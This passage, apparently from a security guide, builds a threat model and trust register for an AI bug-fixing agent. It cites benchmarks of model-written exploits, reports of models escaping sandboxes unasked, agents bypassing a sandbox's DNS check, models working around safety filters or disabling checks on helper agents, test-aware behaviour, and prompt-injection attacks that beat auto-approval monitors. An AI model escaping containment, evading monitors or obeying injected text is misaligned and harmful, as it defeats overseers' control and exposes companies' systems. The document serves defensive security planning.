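*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent receives the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to build an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. The agent proves it has succeeded by obtaining a secret value, or flag, that only such code can read. A second agent checks that the exploit used the intended bug.

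In May 2026, with standard defences off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17 percent), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13 percent) and GPT-5.4 on 54 (6 percent). None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15.

For a threat model, the number of flags a model captured is more informative than its number of successes, which excludes runs where it exploited a bug other than the intended one. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, often by finding a different bug that was easier to exploit. A benchmark has good reason to disqualify those runs, but a company's server is compromised whichever bug the attacker uses.

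The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on. Mythos Preview still solved 45 of its 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120, GPT-5.4 solved three, and the other models solved none. Standard defences therefore stop most of these exploits, but the ones that still work come from the strongest models.

Later results quickly made this position out of date. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100 percent on ExploitBench, a related test, so that test can no longer measure the model's limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and 17 to 39 percent on hard ones.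 Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, "Elite".

### Tests of sandbox strength

ExploitGym's kernel tasks also test sandboxes. The agent's process runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, and to reach the flag it has to gain kernel privileges that the sandbox denies it. GPT-5.5 did this on 22 of the 193 tasks and Mythos Preview on 12, while no other model managed more than one. With the standard kernel protections on, the counts fell to 8 and 3. Each escape used a known bug in an unpatched kernel, so the results matter more for a company that patches slowly than for one that patches the same day. The tasks did not test whether the agent could escape the virtual machine.

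Models have also escaped sandboxes that nobody asked them to attack. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in ExploitGym runs, also involved a previously unknown vulnerability.

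Some escape tests measure willingness instead of skill. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities but less likely to escape in controlled tests. R&D World describes an OpenAI test, modelled on ExploitGym, that included honeypots, which are decoy targets that reveal when an agent attacks things it should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56 percent of samples, while GPT-6 Astra avoided them.

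Better behaviour should reduce how often a misaligned model causes trouble, but it should not change the threat model's description of what the attacker can do. An outsider can supply the harmful intention through prompt injection, so the company has to plan for what the model is able to do.

### Why a measured figure may be wrong

A provider's safety filters can completely change a test result. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with these filters off, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls standard for security evaluations. When they restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88 percent of runs before the agent used any tools, and the remaining runs made no progress towards an exploit. GPT-5.5's score is 120 or zero, depending on the configuration. The company should use the figure without filters unless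 it is prepared to list the provider's filter as a trusted component. The filters in that test were applied to an undisguised request to write an exploit, and an attacker would presumably disguise the request.

Scores also drop when elicitation is weak, meaning that the test doesn't give the model the instructions, tools and time it needs to show its full ability. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, apparently because Opus 4.7 often decided that a bug was not exploitable and stopped, after 14 minutes on average. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks when Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours. Together, all the models' runs solved 239 tasks. The main results also allow only one attempt per task, whereas a real attacker can try again.

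Testers can also pick the wrong version or the wrong test. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement about Mythos Preview's skill to people having tested an earlier version, and part to benchmarks on which the leading models already scored close to the maximum.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or hide what it can do. In automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness influenced a choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from the system card and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair, because nobody can correct a score for test awareness without knowing the direction and size of its effect. The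 table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists, among the report's limitations, the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

Confidence intervals can account for small samples. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent. When all n attempts fail, the upper end of the interval is approximately 3/n. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to get secrets out of an assistant running Opus 4.6 all failed. The true success rate could still be 0.05 percent, or 5 in 10,000 hostile inputs.

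Test results cover only attackers like the ones who took part. Willison warns that somebody with a more sophisticated approach might still get through, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. They describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. But participants may have put in less effort than a real attacker would, since the prizes totaled $40,000 and an attacker after a company's source code may have far more to spend.

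Finally, the capability line in a threat model can go out of date when a new version of the model is released. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A line that was accurate in early September was out of date about ten weeks later.

### A margin for the next model

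Offensive skill improves too unevenly between releases for a team to allow for progress by multiplying the latest score by the usual improvement. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, total successes on ExploitGym rose by a factor of 2.2, but successes on kernel tasks rose from 1 to 22, when a team that had doubled the earlier kernel score would have planned for 2.

It is safer to ask whether any available model has done that kind of thing at all:

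- For skill, if any current model has completed a type of task at least once with standard defences on, write that the attacker can do it. If none has, write that the attacker cannot do it yet, and give the line an expiry date.
- For injection, take the highest single-attempt rate that an adaptive attacker achieved in a similar setting, without safeguards the company cannot vouch for. Use the upper end of the confidence interval if the sample is small, and give no credit for a newer model until somebody has published a comparable rate.
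- Convert the rate into expected successes over the period until the next review.
- Redo the column whenever the model changes, including when the provider changes it behind the same product name.

The rule for skill would have worked on the kernel tasks. GPT-5.4 solved only one, but it did so with the protections on, so a team following the rule would have assumed that the attacker could exploit the kernel even before GPT-5.5 arrived. A team that looked only at Claude Opus 4.6 would not have made that assumption, because the model's single kernel exploit failed against the protections. This is why the rule refers to "any current model" and why there is an expiry date.

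Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the filters on Fable 5.1 because of the model's increased cyber capabilities, and accepts that the filters will block some harmless work. In a threat model, a margin usually requires extra engineering, such as faster patching or a second layer of isolation. That work seems worthwhile where wrongly assuming the model cannot do something would expose the company's other machines.

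### The capability column

Suppose the invented company's agent handles 10,000 bug reports a year and 500 of them lead it to read hostile text. The closest published injection success rate is 7.03 percent, for Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, which gives 35 successful injections a year. The 0.1 percent rate from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark would give one every two years. Most hostile text will be cruder than Shade's attacks, so 35 is a planning figure rather than a forecast. At the 7.03 percent rate, an outsider with ten tries has a probability of about 0.5 of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

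For the misaligned model, the best starting point is Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. Fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses showed the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with the checks disabled. At 50 responses per bug fix, the company's agent produces 500,000 responses a year, so the same rate would mean up to 50 cases a year. The actual number could be higher because monitoring may miss some cases.

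Coordinated instances can share whatever one of them achieves. If a trick has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working in any one run, it has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in a year of about 10,000 runs. Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which Claude complied 24 times out of 25, is a rough guide to how often the model would comply with a developer who misuses it. Because the exercise used one prompt and a small sample, the company may as well assume that the model will always comply.

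| Attacker | Capability to assume until the model changes |
|---|---|
| Mistaken model | Can take any action the harness permits, in any run, but builds no deliberate exploit |
| Injected model | Outside text takes control with probability 0.07 per hostile input and about 0.5 in ten tries; the model can then use all of a misaligned model's skills |
| Misaligned model | Works around a check up to 50 times a year; can turn an unpatched kernel flaw into a sandbox escape and can find new flaws in software it can reach; cannot yet solve challenges like Irregular's top tier |
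| Coordinated instances | Can do whatever any single run can do, with 10,000 tries a year and shared results |
| Misusing developer | Can get a harmful request carried out on the first try if it looks like routine work |

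## Listing trusted components and justifying each one

The company now knows what its attackers can do. What stands in their way is a kernel, a firewall, a few servers and some people, and the security argument holds only if these behave as expected. A *trust register* is a table with one row for each of them. To fill it in, the team:

1. lists every component that a guarantee depends on;
2. asks whether the agent can influence the component's input;
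3. writes down the reason for trusting it;
4. writes down what fails if the component fails.

### Finding the components

Starting from the guarantees is easier than starting from a diagram of the system. For each guarantee, the team checks each part in turn and lists it if its worst possible behavior would break the guarantee. For example, the company wants nobody to use the repository token for anything except the agent's work. That guarantee depends on the credential store that holds the token, the harness that uses it and the kernel (the core of the operating system) underneath both. If the sandbox is a virtual machine on the same server, the guarantee also depends on the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, because an agent that escaped the sandbox would be on the server that holds the token.

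Some of the parts on the list don't look like security software. The policy file is only text, but someone who can edit it doesn't need to defeat the monitor that reads it. Claude Code used to load a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and Anthropic found that those settings could include commands to run. Logs don't prevent attacks, but the company needs them to detect or investigate one.

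The exercise also helps settle the dispute over whether the model's weights belong on the list. If the design treats every reply as hostile, someone who tampered with the weights would gain nothing that a misaligned model didn't already have, so the weights can be left off. The model provider has to be listed because it receives the source code. The weights have to be listed too as long as the harness sends out web search queries that the model wrote, because the privacy of the code then depends partly on the model not putting code in them. The register should record this dependence.

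### What the agent can influence

The second step is to check whether the agent chooses any of the data that the component interprets. For most components, it does. A proxy, which forwards the sandbox's network traffic, reads addresses the agent picked, and the package mirror reads library names it picked. Logs consist largely of the agent's own text, which becomes a problem if another model reads them. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff posted the working prompt in the company's internal Slack, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent read it.

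An agent can also change the facts that a check relies on. In *ai safety vs security*, Alderson describes an OpenAI sandbox that allowed connections to any name ending in the address of Microsoft's cloud storage. The sandbox checked the name, which the agents controlled. They invented a name with the right ending, then edited a file inside the sandbox that matches names to machines so that the name pointed wherever they liked.

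Isolating an agent can also make it harder for defenders to monitor. Business customers asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't see activity inside Claude Cowork. The virtual machine used to contain the agent was also blocking the software's access. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

### Six kinds of reason

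The reasons for trusting a component, from roughly strongest to weakest, are formal proof, long exposure to skilled attackers, attestation, audit, vendor contract and bare assumption. They are ordered by how hard it would be for a hostile model to prove them wrong.

A *formal proof* covers every input, including those no tester thought of. When Wu and colleagues tested their solver-based monitor in two scenarios, no attack succeeded and the monitor blocked no legitimate actions. But a proof covers only the rules someone wrote down, and theirs also assumes that the logical description of each action matches what actually runs. Few of the components an ordinary company uses come with a proof.

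*Long exposure to skilled attackers* is the best reason most companies will have to trust a component. Anthropic's products rely on hypervisors, on gVisor, which stands between a program and the kernel, and on seccomp, a Linux feature that limits what a program may ask the kernel to do. Well-resourced attackers had been attacking gVisor and seccomp for years before agents existed, so Anthropic's reviewers concentrated on the newer parts the company had built around them. The older layers held, but Anthropic's own egress proxy failed and let files out through an approved address. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is the one a team built itself. The proxy did have a harder job, because it had to decide which traffic was acceptable while gVisor only had to keep a program in. This is also only one company's experience, but it is still a good guide to where a team should spend its reviewing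 time.

Exposure to human attackers is now a weaker reason to trust a component, however. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a researcher asking OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. The post counts three escapes, although the first crashed the computer before the exploit worked. After an update, the model used flaws whose fixes had not yet reached that version of Linux. The researcher then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, and over about 12 hours the model found several unknown flaws and got out again. Schneier (2026) commented "It won't work" when he passed on the finding in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

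That software had faced skilled attackers for many years. The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, a younger virtual machine system designed to expose very little to the program inside, although it crashed the host and might have escaped with more time. Since age is not enough to justify trusting a component, a better entry in the register would be that the component has a small interface, has all current patches, and survived an attempt by a named model on a given date.

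A component's good reputation also doesn't justify trusting a careless installation of it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduces *SandboxEscapeBench*, a test that puts a model in a container with a planted weakness, such as a configuration mistake or an excessive privilege. The container runs inside a second sandbox with no known flaws. Models found and exploited the weaknesses, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the leading models do so reliably for common misconfigurations and unpatched software. A larger token budget can raise their success rate considerably.

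*Attestation* is evidence from the hardware about which code is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. Whoever relies on the software compares this fingerprint with the expected one. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that uses attestation to protect agents from the company that owns the servers. Omega also fingerprints the models, prompts and other parts that shape an agent's behaviour, so a customer can check which model did the work.

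Once a component has passed the check, Bodea and colleagues assume that it behaves as its fingerprint implies, and they do not defend against its later compromise. A matching fingerprint does not rule out bugs in a proxy or misalignment in a model, because either could have been present when the fingerprint was taken. Attestation is most useful alongside other reasons to trust a component. It can show that the code now running is the code an auditor examined, or reveal that a provider has replaced the model behind an unchanged product name.

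An *audit* is an expert's opinion of one version of a component, within an agreed scope, and the scope can exclude the question that matters. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Alderson points out that the terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards work, so nobody can cite METR's review as a reason to trust OpenAI's sandboxes. Anthropic released the code of its Claude Code sandbox so that others could audit it, but publishing code isn't an audit, and someone still has to do one.

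A *vendor contract* gives the company a remedy after a failure but does not prevent one. It is often the only available reason to trust a hosted service. Anthropic notes that a team can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, while a remote tool can change at any time after the team approves it. This is an argument for running components locally when possible.

The weakest justification is the *bare assumption*. Every register contains some, and Bodea and colleagues explicitly assume that the security hardware works and that standard cryptography is sound. A bare assumption does little harm when the agent can't influence the component, but a row where it can needs attention first.

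### The human approver

Many designs leave the final decision to a person, and the register should treat that person like any other component. In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, users approved roughly 93 percent of permission requests.

Anthropic's 93 percent figure is the share of all requests that users approve, and most of those requests were presumably fine. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that users approve, and it could be much lower or higher. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful and users approve 930. The 70 refusals might include all 10 harmful requests, for a miss rate of zero, or none of them, for a miss rate of 100 percent. Even a perfect reviewer would have approved 990. The approval rate implies a miss rate above zero only if more than 7 percent of requests are harmful. If 10 percent were harmful, users who refused 7 percent of all requests must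 have approved at least three in ten of the harmful ones.

The figure does show that users had little reason to expect any given request to be harmful, and that they had to approve about 13 requests for every one they rejected. Anthropic reports that users paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew. It calls this *approval fatigue* and says it appeared within weeks of launch. Compared with new users, experienced users let the agent proceed without asking for approval about twice as often, but they also interrupted it more often. They had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention if they notice when the agent goes off course.

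The people who review alarms also get tired. In a passage Alderson quotes, Anthropic says human reviewers dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms and left the environments in use too long.

A company can measure how often its reviewers approve harmful requests by planting some among the real ones. If reviewers approve 10 of 50 planted requests, the rate is about 20 percent. A hostile model might disguise its requests better than the testers did, since the agent writes both the command and the explanation that the approver reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people also weaken a system in other roles, as when an administrator sets too loose a policy or a developer introduces a bug in the monitor.

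Reducing the number of requests is easier than changing the people who approve them. The invented company's agent produces about 500,000 responses a year. If most of them led to a tool call that needed approval, 20 developers would each face about 100 requests every working day. If the developers approved only finished branches, each would read about two branches a day.

### Two checks that fail together

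Teams often answer doubts about one check by adding another. Suppose that each of two checks misses 10 percent of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, the second catches nine-tenths of what the first missed, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent gets past both. If they fail on exactly the same actions, the second adds nothing and 10 percent gets through. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

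Teams usually know the first factor and guess the second. The company plans for 35 successful injections a year. Two checks that fail independently would let through about one every three years, while two that always fail together would let through three or four every year. A pair can also miss less than 1 percent of injections if each check is good at catching the ones the other tends to miss.

When the checker is a second copy of the agent's own model, the result is probably near the bad end of that range. Text that persuades one copy will probably persuade the other if both read it, and both copies share any misalignment in the weights. A checker built on a different model is better, but still not independent. Zou estimated that 15 to 50 percent of attacks transfer from one model to another. If attacks transfer from an agent to its checker at the same rate, a checker that misses 10 percent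 of harmful actions overall would miss 15 to 50 percent of those that come from a successful attack on the agent.

The justification for trusting a monitor should cover its inputs as well as its weights. The monitors that missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident had read the model's reasoning and accepted its mistaken premise. A monitor that sees only the proposed action and the policy can't pick up a mistaken premise from that reasoning, but it has less information to work with.

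Even two checks with unrelated weaknesses may both fail against a deliberate attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers developed one attack on the model and another on its guard, then combined them to get past both. The 1 percent figure assumes that failures arise by chance, which doesn't hold for an attacker who can try many times. The paper says that a second model improves protection but argues against making it the reference monitor, because nobody can specify exactly what it will allow.

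Claude Code's *auto mode*, in which a model approves or blocks actions in place of the user, illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic says it catches about 83 percent of overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user asked for. Willison (2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that, by Rehberger's account, gets past auto mode 80 percent of the time. The figures are compatible because the first is an average over a model's ordinary excesses and the second is for one attack designed to succeed. In a few runs of the attack, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A team that adds a checker should therefore also consider what happens when it wrongly blocks an action.

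Ordinary software layers can share a weakness too. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, but the kernel inside the machine enforces four of them. An agent that gained full control of that kernel would defeat all four and leave only the two that work from outside, so counting six separate layers would badly overestimate the protection. Anthropic designed the machine with this in mind and kept the inner four minimal.

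### Assuming that the monitor holds

Like Wu and colleagues, Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, treats the model as fully hostile and places the monitor out of its reach. The agent is separate from the engine that checks and carries out its actions. It may send the engine requests designed to read, exhaust or bypass these checks, which makes this threat model more demanding than Wu and colleagues'. But the adversary can't run code on the host outside the agent system or alter the engine's program.

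These assumptions let researchers study one question at a time. Fokou's tests skip the model and send harmful tool calls straight to the engine, as if the agent were already compromised. The default configuration blocked 98.9 percent of 280 attacks, so about three got through, and the strictest configuration blocked them all. These results are good evidence about the engine's decisions, but much weaker evidence about whether a model could exploit a memory bug in the engine.

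*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead requires the monitor to withstand attack by the model. Suppose someone reports that a malformed tool call crashes the monitor and later calls go through unchecked. If the threat model assumes the adversary cannot bypass the monitor, the team could reply that the report is out of scope, whereas under the requirement the flaw is a serious bug.

Each row of the register still needs a reason to believe its requirement is met, because stating a requirement doesn't show that anyone has met it. The team can use the requirement to work out what kind of reason to look for. For example, "The agent cannot modify the policy file" should be accompanied by the permission setting that prevents this and the date someone last tried to modify the file.

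### Whether sandboxing suffices

The incidents of 2026 divided people over how far the sandbox can be trusted. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer, tries to judge other people's arguments on the question. He strongly criticizes OpenAI's handling of its escaped agents. Staff saw an agent posting to a shared message board in late May and did nothing. After the agents crashed the package service in July, the team rebuilt the server without fixing a known flaw in its kernel.

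Many security engineers think failures like these fully explain the escape. Willison quotes one of them, Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way, and that the news surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Alderson argues that a control has to work every time against the flaw it is meant to fix, and that AI companies have become too used to defences that usually work. On this view, the remedy is competent sandboxing, which the industry largely knows how to do.

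Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, contrast this with the view common among AI safety researchers, who see the incidents mainly as alignment failures. They expect escapes to become more frequent and damaging as agents grow more capable and learn to reason covertly. The Trail of Bits experiment lends some support to the worry about capability, because the last escape didn't depend on an administrator forgetting to apply a published patch.

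*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which blames the OpenAI incident on incomplete mediation, also points to a real advantage of explicit rules. If a team narrows what an agent may do and the enforcement stays sound, everything the old rules prohibited remains prohibited. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this. However, the other side doubts that the enforcement will stay sound.

Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, and that extra money is better spent on controlling agents than on aligning them. But they don't think applying 30-year-old security methods is enough to control agents, and they expect control to keep up only if companies invest in it.

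Stronger sandboxes are possible. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor for powerful models that would cut the machine off from all networks, enforce the separation in hardware, and include fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant. The bug-fixing agent couldn't work without a network, because an outside provider runs its model and its sandbox has to fetch libraries.

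In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green also points out that the notes OpenAI's agents exchanged through the package service changed what the recipients did. If personal agents could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents, they would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Stronger containment would not solve this problem, because people give personal agents access to email on purpose and the agents would not need to break out of anything.

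The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) says that a sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a resource, but a separate control must limit what the agent may do there. In CoSAI's example, an agent had permission to call a gym's booking service, but nothing limited whose reservation it could change.

Whether a sandbox contains an agent therefore depends largely on engineering, and Firecracker's result suggests that good engineering still helps a great deal. But even a perfect sandbox would not prevent an agent from misusing the openings its job requires. The bug-fixing agent, for example, must be able to send out a branch. Each opening needs its own row and justification in the register.

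### The register for the bug-fixing agent

Suppose the company runs the sandbox in Firecracker, and a firewall lets the sandbox connect only to the package mirror. A second model, from a different provider, checks each search query for source code before the harness sends it. The harness keeps its logs on another server.

| Component | Can the agent influence its input? | Reason for trusting it | What fails with it |
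|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and hypervisor | Yes, with any program it runs | Long exposure, a small interface and current patches; the reason lapses when a stronger model appears | Everything, while the harness and token are on the same server |
| Harness, including the monitor | Yes, through every tool call and result | Internal audit; the code is new and the company wrote it | Control over the token and every other tool |
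| Firewall and egress proxy | Yes, it picks the addresses and contents | Audit of a rule that allows one fixed address | Privacy of the code; isolation from other machines |
| Package mirror | Yes, through the libraries it requests | Bare assumption | Privacy of the code; separation between runs |
| Credential store | Only through the harness | Long exposure of the software | Control over the token |
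| Policy file | No, if it stays outside the sandbox and the repository | Audit of each change by a second person | Whatever the altered rule protected |
| Logs | Yes, it writes most of the text | Audit; the agent's server can add entries but not delete them | Detection and investigation |
| Repository service | Yes, through the branch | Vendor contract, plus a test that the token cannot merge | Approval of changes to the main code |
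| Build server | Yes, it runs code the model wrote | Bare assumption | Isolation from other machines; any secrets on the server |
| Approving developer | Yes, through the change and its description | Bare assumption until a test with planted flaws | Quality of the main code |
| Checker model | Yes, it reads the agent's queries | Measured miss rate, if the company tests it; no guarantee rests on it alone | One layer of protection against leaks through search |
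| Model provider | Yes, through every message | Vendor contract | Privacy of the code |
| Search service | Yes, through every query that passes the checker | Vendor contract | Privacy of any code in the queries |
| Model weights | Not applicable | None; the design treats the model as hostile | Privacy of the code, through search queries that the checker misses |

The package mirror and the build server stand out because the agent can influence both and the company has only assumed that they are safe. OpenAI's agents got out through a package service that did the same job as the mirror. The company can stock its mirror in advance, stop it from fetching libraries on demand, make it read-only to the sandbox, and then pay for an audit of the much simpler service that remains. The build server violates one of the company's guarantees, because the agent was not supposed to reach it but every branch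 runs there. Each build needs a fresh virtual machine with no secrets and no route to other machines.

Moving the sandbox to a separate server would also let the company remove the word "everything" from the first row, because an agent that escapes would no longer find the token or the policy file on the same server. The company could also pair the checker with a component that fails differently, such as a plain program that compares each query with the source code and blocks long matches. A hostile model could get past the program by rewording the code, and might get past the checker by persuasion, but it would have to do both in the same query.

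## Choosing non-goals

The company's register still contains risks that it can't remove. A hostile model could reword source code to get it past both checks on search queries, and the model provider can read everything it receives. The threat model has to list such risks as non-goals, which many policies call "out of scope". The wording needs care because the team will use it months later to accept or reject a reported flaw.

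### Five kinds of non-goal

An *excluded attacker* is someone the system doesn't try to stop. Omega, which protects agents from the company that owns the servers, has no defence against physical attacks, side channels (leaks through by-products such as timing) or denial of service. Excluding denial of service is easy to justify because Bodea and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the cloud infrastructure, including the software that schedules agents. An attacker with that control can stop the agents from running.

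Other risks belong to *a part owned by someone else*. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that checks every action an agent requests and every delivery of labelled data. The runtime can refuse to send a confidential file to an unapproved address, but it can't stop an approved recipient from forwarding the file. Similarly, GitHub, which hosts code and sells the Copilot coding assistant, sends reports about one Copilot extension to Microsoft because Microsoft maintains that extension.

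An *unsupported configuration* is a way of running the system that its designers didn't plan for. Omega requires particular AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips that can protect data from the server's owner. Zhang's runtime has no public interface for remote administration, so adding one creates an unsupported configuration. OpenClaw, a personal agent that people reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp, is designed for installations whose users all trust one another, so one user being able to read another's chat history doesn't count as a flaw. People who need separation are expected to run separate installations.

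*A property never promised* is one that the system may help provide but its makers don't guarantee. Zhang claims that if hostile text changes a model's plan, the actions in the new plan still have to pass the checks, but not that the runtime prevents the change. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves that a monitor can keep a security-testing agent to the targets, methods, budget and reporting channels its operator authorised. The proof covers the network requests, file operations and programs that the monitor sees, but not information that the agent hides in the timing or contents of permitted requests.

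David and colleagues also have a middle category, "mitigation", for checks that help but that an attacker can bypass, such as a scan for database attacks inside a web request that the contract allows. Their guarantees also depend on the attacker. If the target system records everything the agent does, contacting it already gives information away, so the guarantee about disclosure becomes "limited". The guarantee that the agent stays on authorised targets still holds.

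Finally, *an accepted risk* is one that the designers could reduce but choose not to because of the drawbacks of doing so. Omega checks a component before use and doesn't defend against its later compromise. Checking the whole stack again before every action would reduce that risk, but Bodea and colleagues found that it adds considerable delay. Omega therefore reuses its measurements of the fixed parts and checks only the parts that change, which leaves some of the risk in place.

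Some non-goals fit more than one kind, but the one the team chooses determines how it handles a report. If someone else owns the part, the team forwards the report. If the configuration is unsupported, the team should ask why the software started. If the report is about a property nobody promised, the team should check whether the marketing implied it. A report about an accepted risk may show that the team underestimated the risk. If the report seems to involve an excluded attacker, the team has to check that the attack requires that attacker's access.

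### Tests for a sound non-goal

A sound non-goal names who owns the risk instead. Anthropic's main bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content), but Anthropic gives a separate address for reporting them. The owner must also be able to act on the risk. If a threat model makes "the user" responsible for a setting the user has never seen, it only hides the problem.

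A non-goal also must not exclude anything the attacker can already do. One version of OpenClaw's security policy rules out reports that require write access to trusted local files, including the agent's memory files. An agent that maintains its own memory normally has to write to those files, so a model compromised by prompt injection already has the access that the policy assumes an attacker lacks. The same version also excludes "prompt injection attacks" altogether.

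GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* has a similar problem. It excludes any vulnerability that requires access to the local system. This made sense when an attacker with local access had already won, but GitHub now offers an agent that works in the user's terminal. Read literally, the rule would exclude a flaw that an injected agent exploits from inside that terminal. Omega's exclusion of physical attacks is also worth reconsidering, because the attacker is the cloud operator, whose staff have physical access to the server.

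A non-goal should not exclude the case the product is sold to handle. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, notes that Anthropic had recently made auto mode the default and made bold claims about its resistance to prompt injection. Rehberger then reported an attack that usually gets past it. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. Rehberger paraphrased Anthropic as saying that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier and was never a security guarantee.

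Each position is reasonable on its own, because a check that usually works can be a good default. But a user who reads the claims and misses the disclaimer will rely on auto mode for more than Anthropic promises. Rehberger concludes that the real boundary is the sandbox and its network controls. Cursor's *Agent Security*, the public documentation for an AI code editor, handles this better. It describes the settings that let an agent run commands without asking as best-effort guardrails, on the same page where users learn how to turn them on.

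Finally, a good non-goal includes the conditions that would reopen it. GitHub does this well for Copilot. A report that hostile text can influence the agent's output is not eligible by itself, but becomes eligible if it demonstrates concrete harm, such as exposing data from another repository. GitHub's coding agent is allowed to read the repository it is working on, so a report about its access is eligible only if it shows the agent reaching a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment. Insecure code in a proposed change is not eligible either, but a change that reaches a protected branch without the required review is.

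A researcher can read those rules before starting work and know what to demonstrate. Another version of OpenClaw's policy comes closer to this standard, because it excludes prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a boundary such as authentication or the sandbox.

### The dispute over two Cursor flaws

Cursor 2 ran its agent's terminal commands inside a sandbox by default, without asking the user each time. In February 2026, the research group Cato AI Labs reported two flaws that let a prompt-injected agent write files outside the project folder, disable the sandbox and run commands with the user's full permissions. The user only had to make an ordinary request that led the agent to read the attacker's text.

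*DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) gives the account of Cato, which found the flaws and reported them to Cursor on 19 February. Cursor rejected the reports four days later because its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers. These are programs that provide agents with outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Cursor applied the exclusion even to standard integrations, such as the official one for Linear, a project tracker. On 26 February, Cato went directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened both reports. Version 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws, although Cursor didn't confirm the second fix until June.

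The public vulnerability catalogue now lists the two flaws as CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549. MITRE's entries, *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) and *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), both describe the attacker as "a malicious agent". The second flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Cursor first placed the report outside its threat model, and about four months later the flaw was rated critical.

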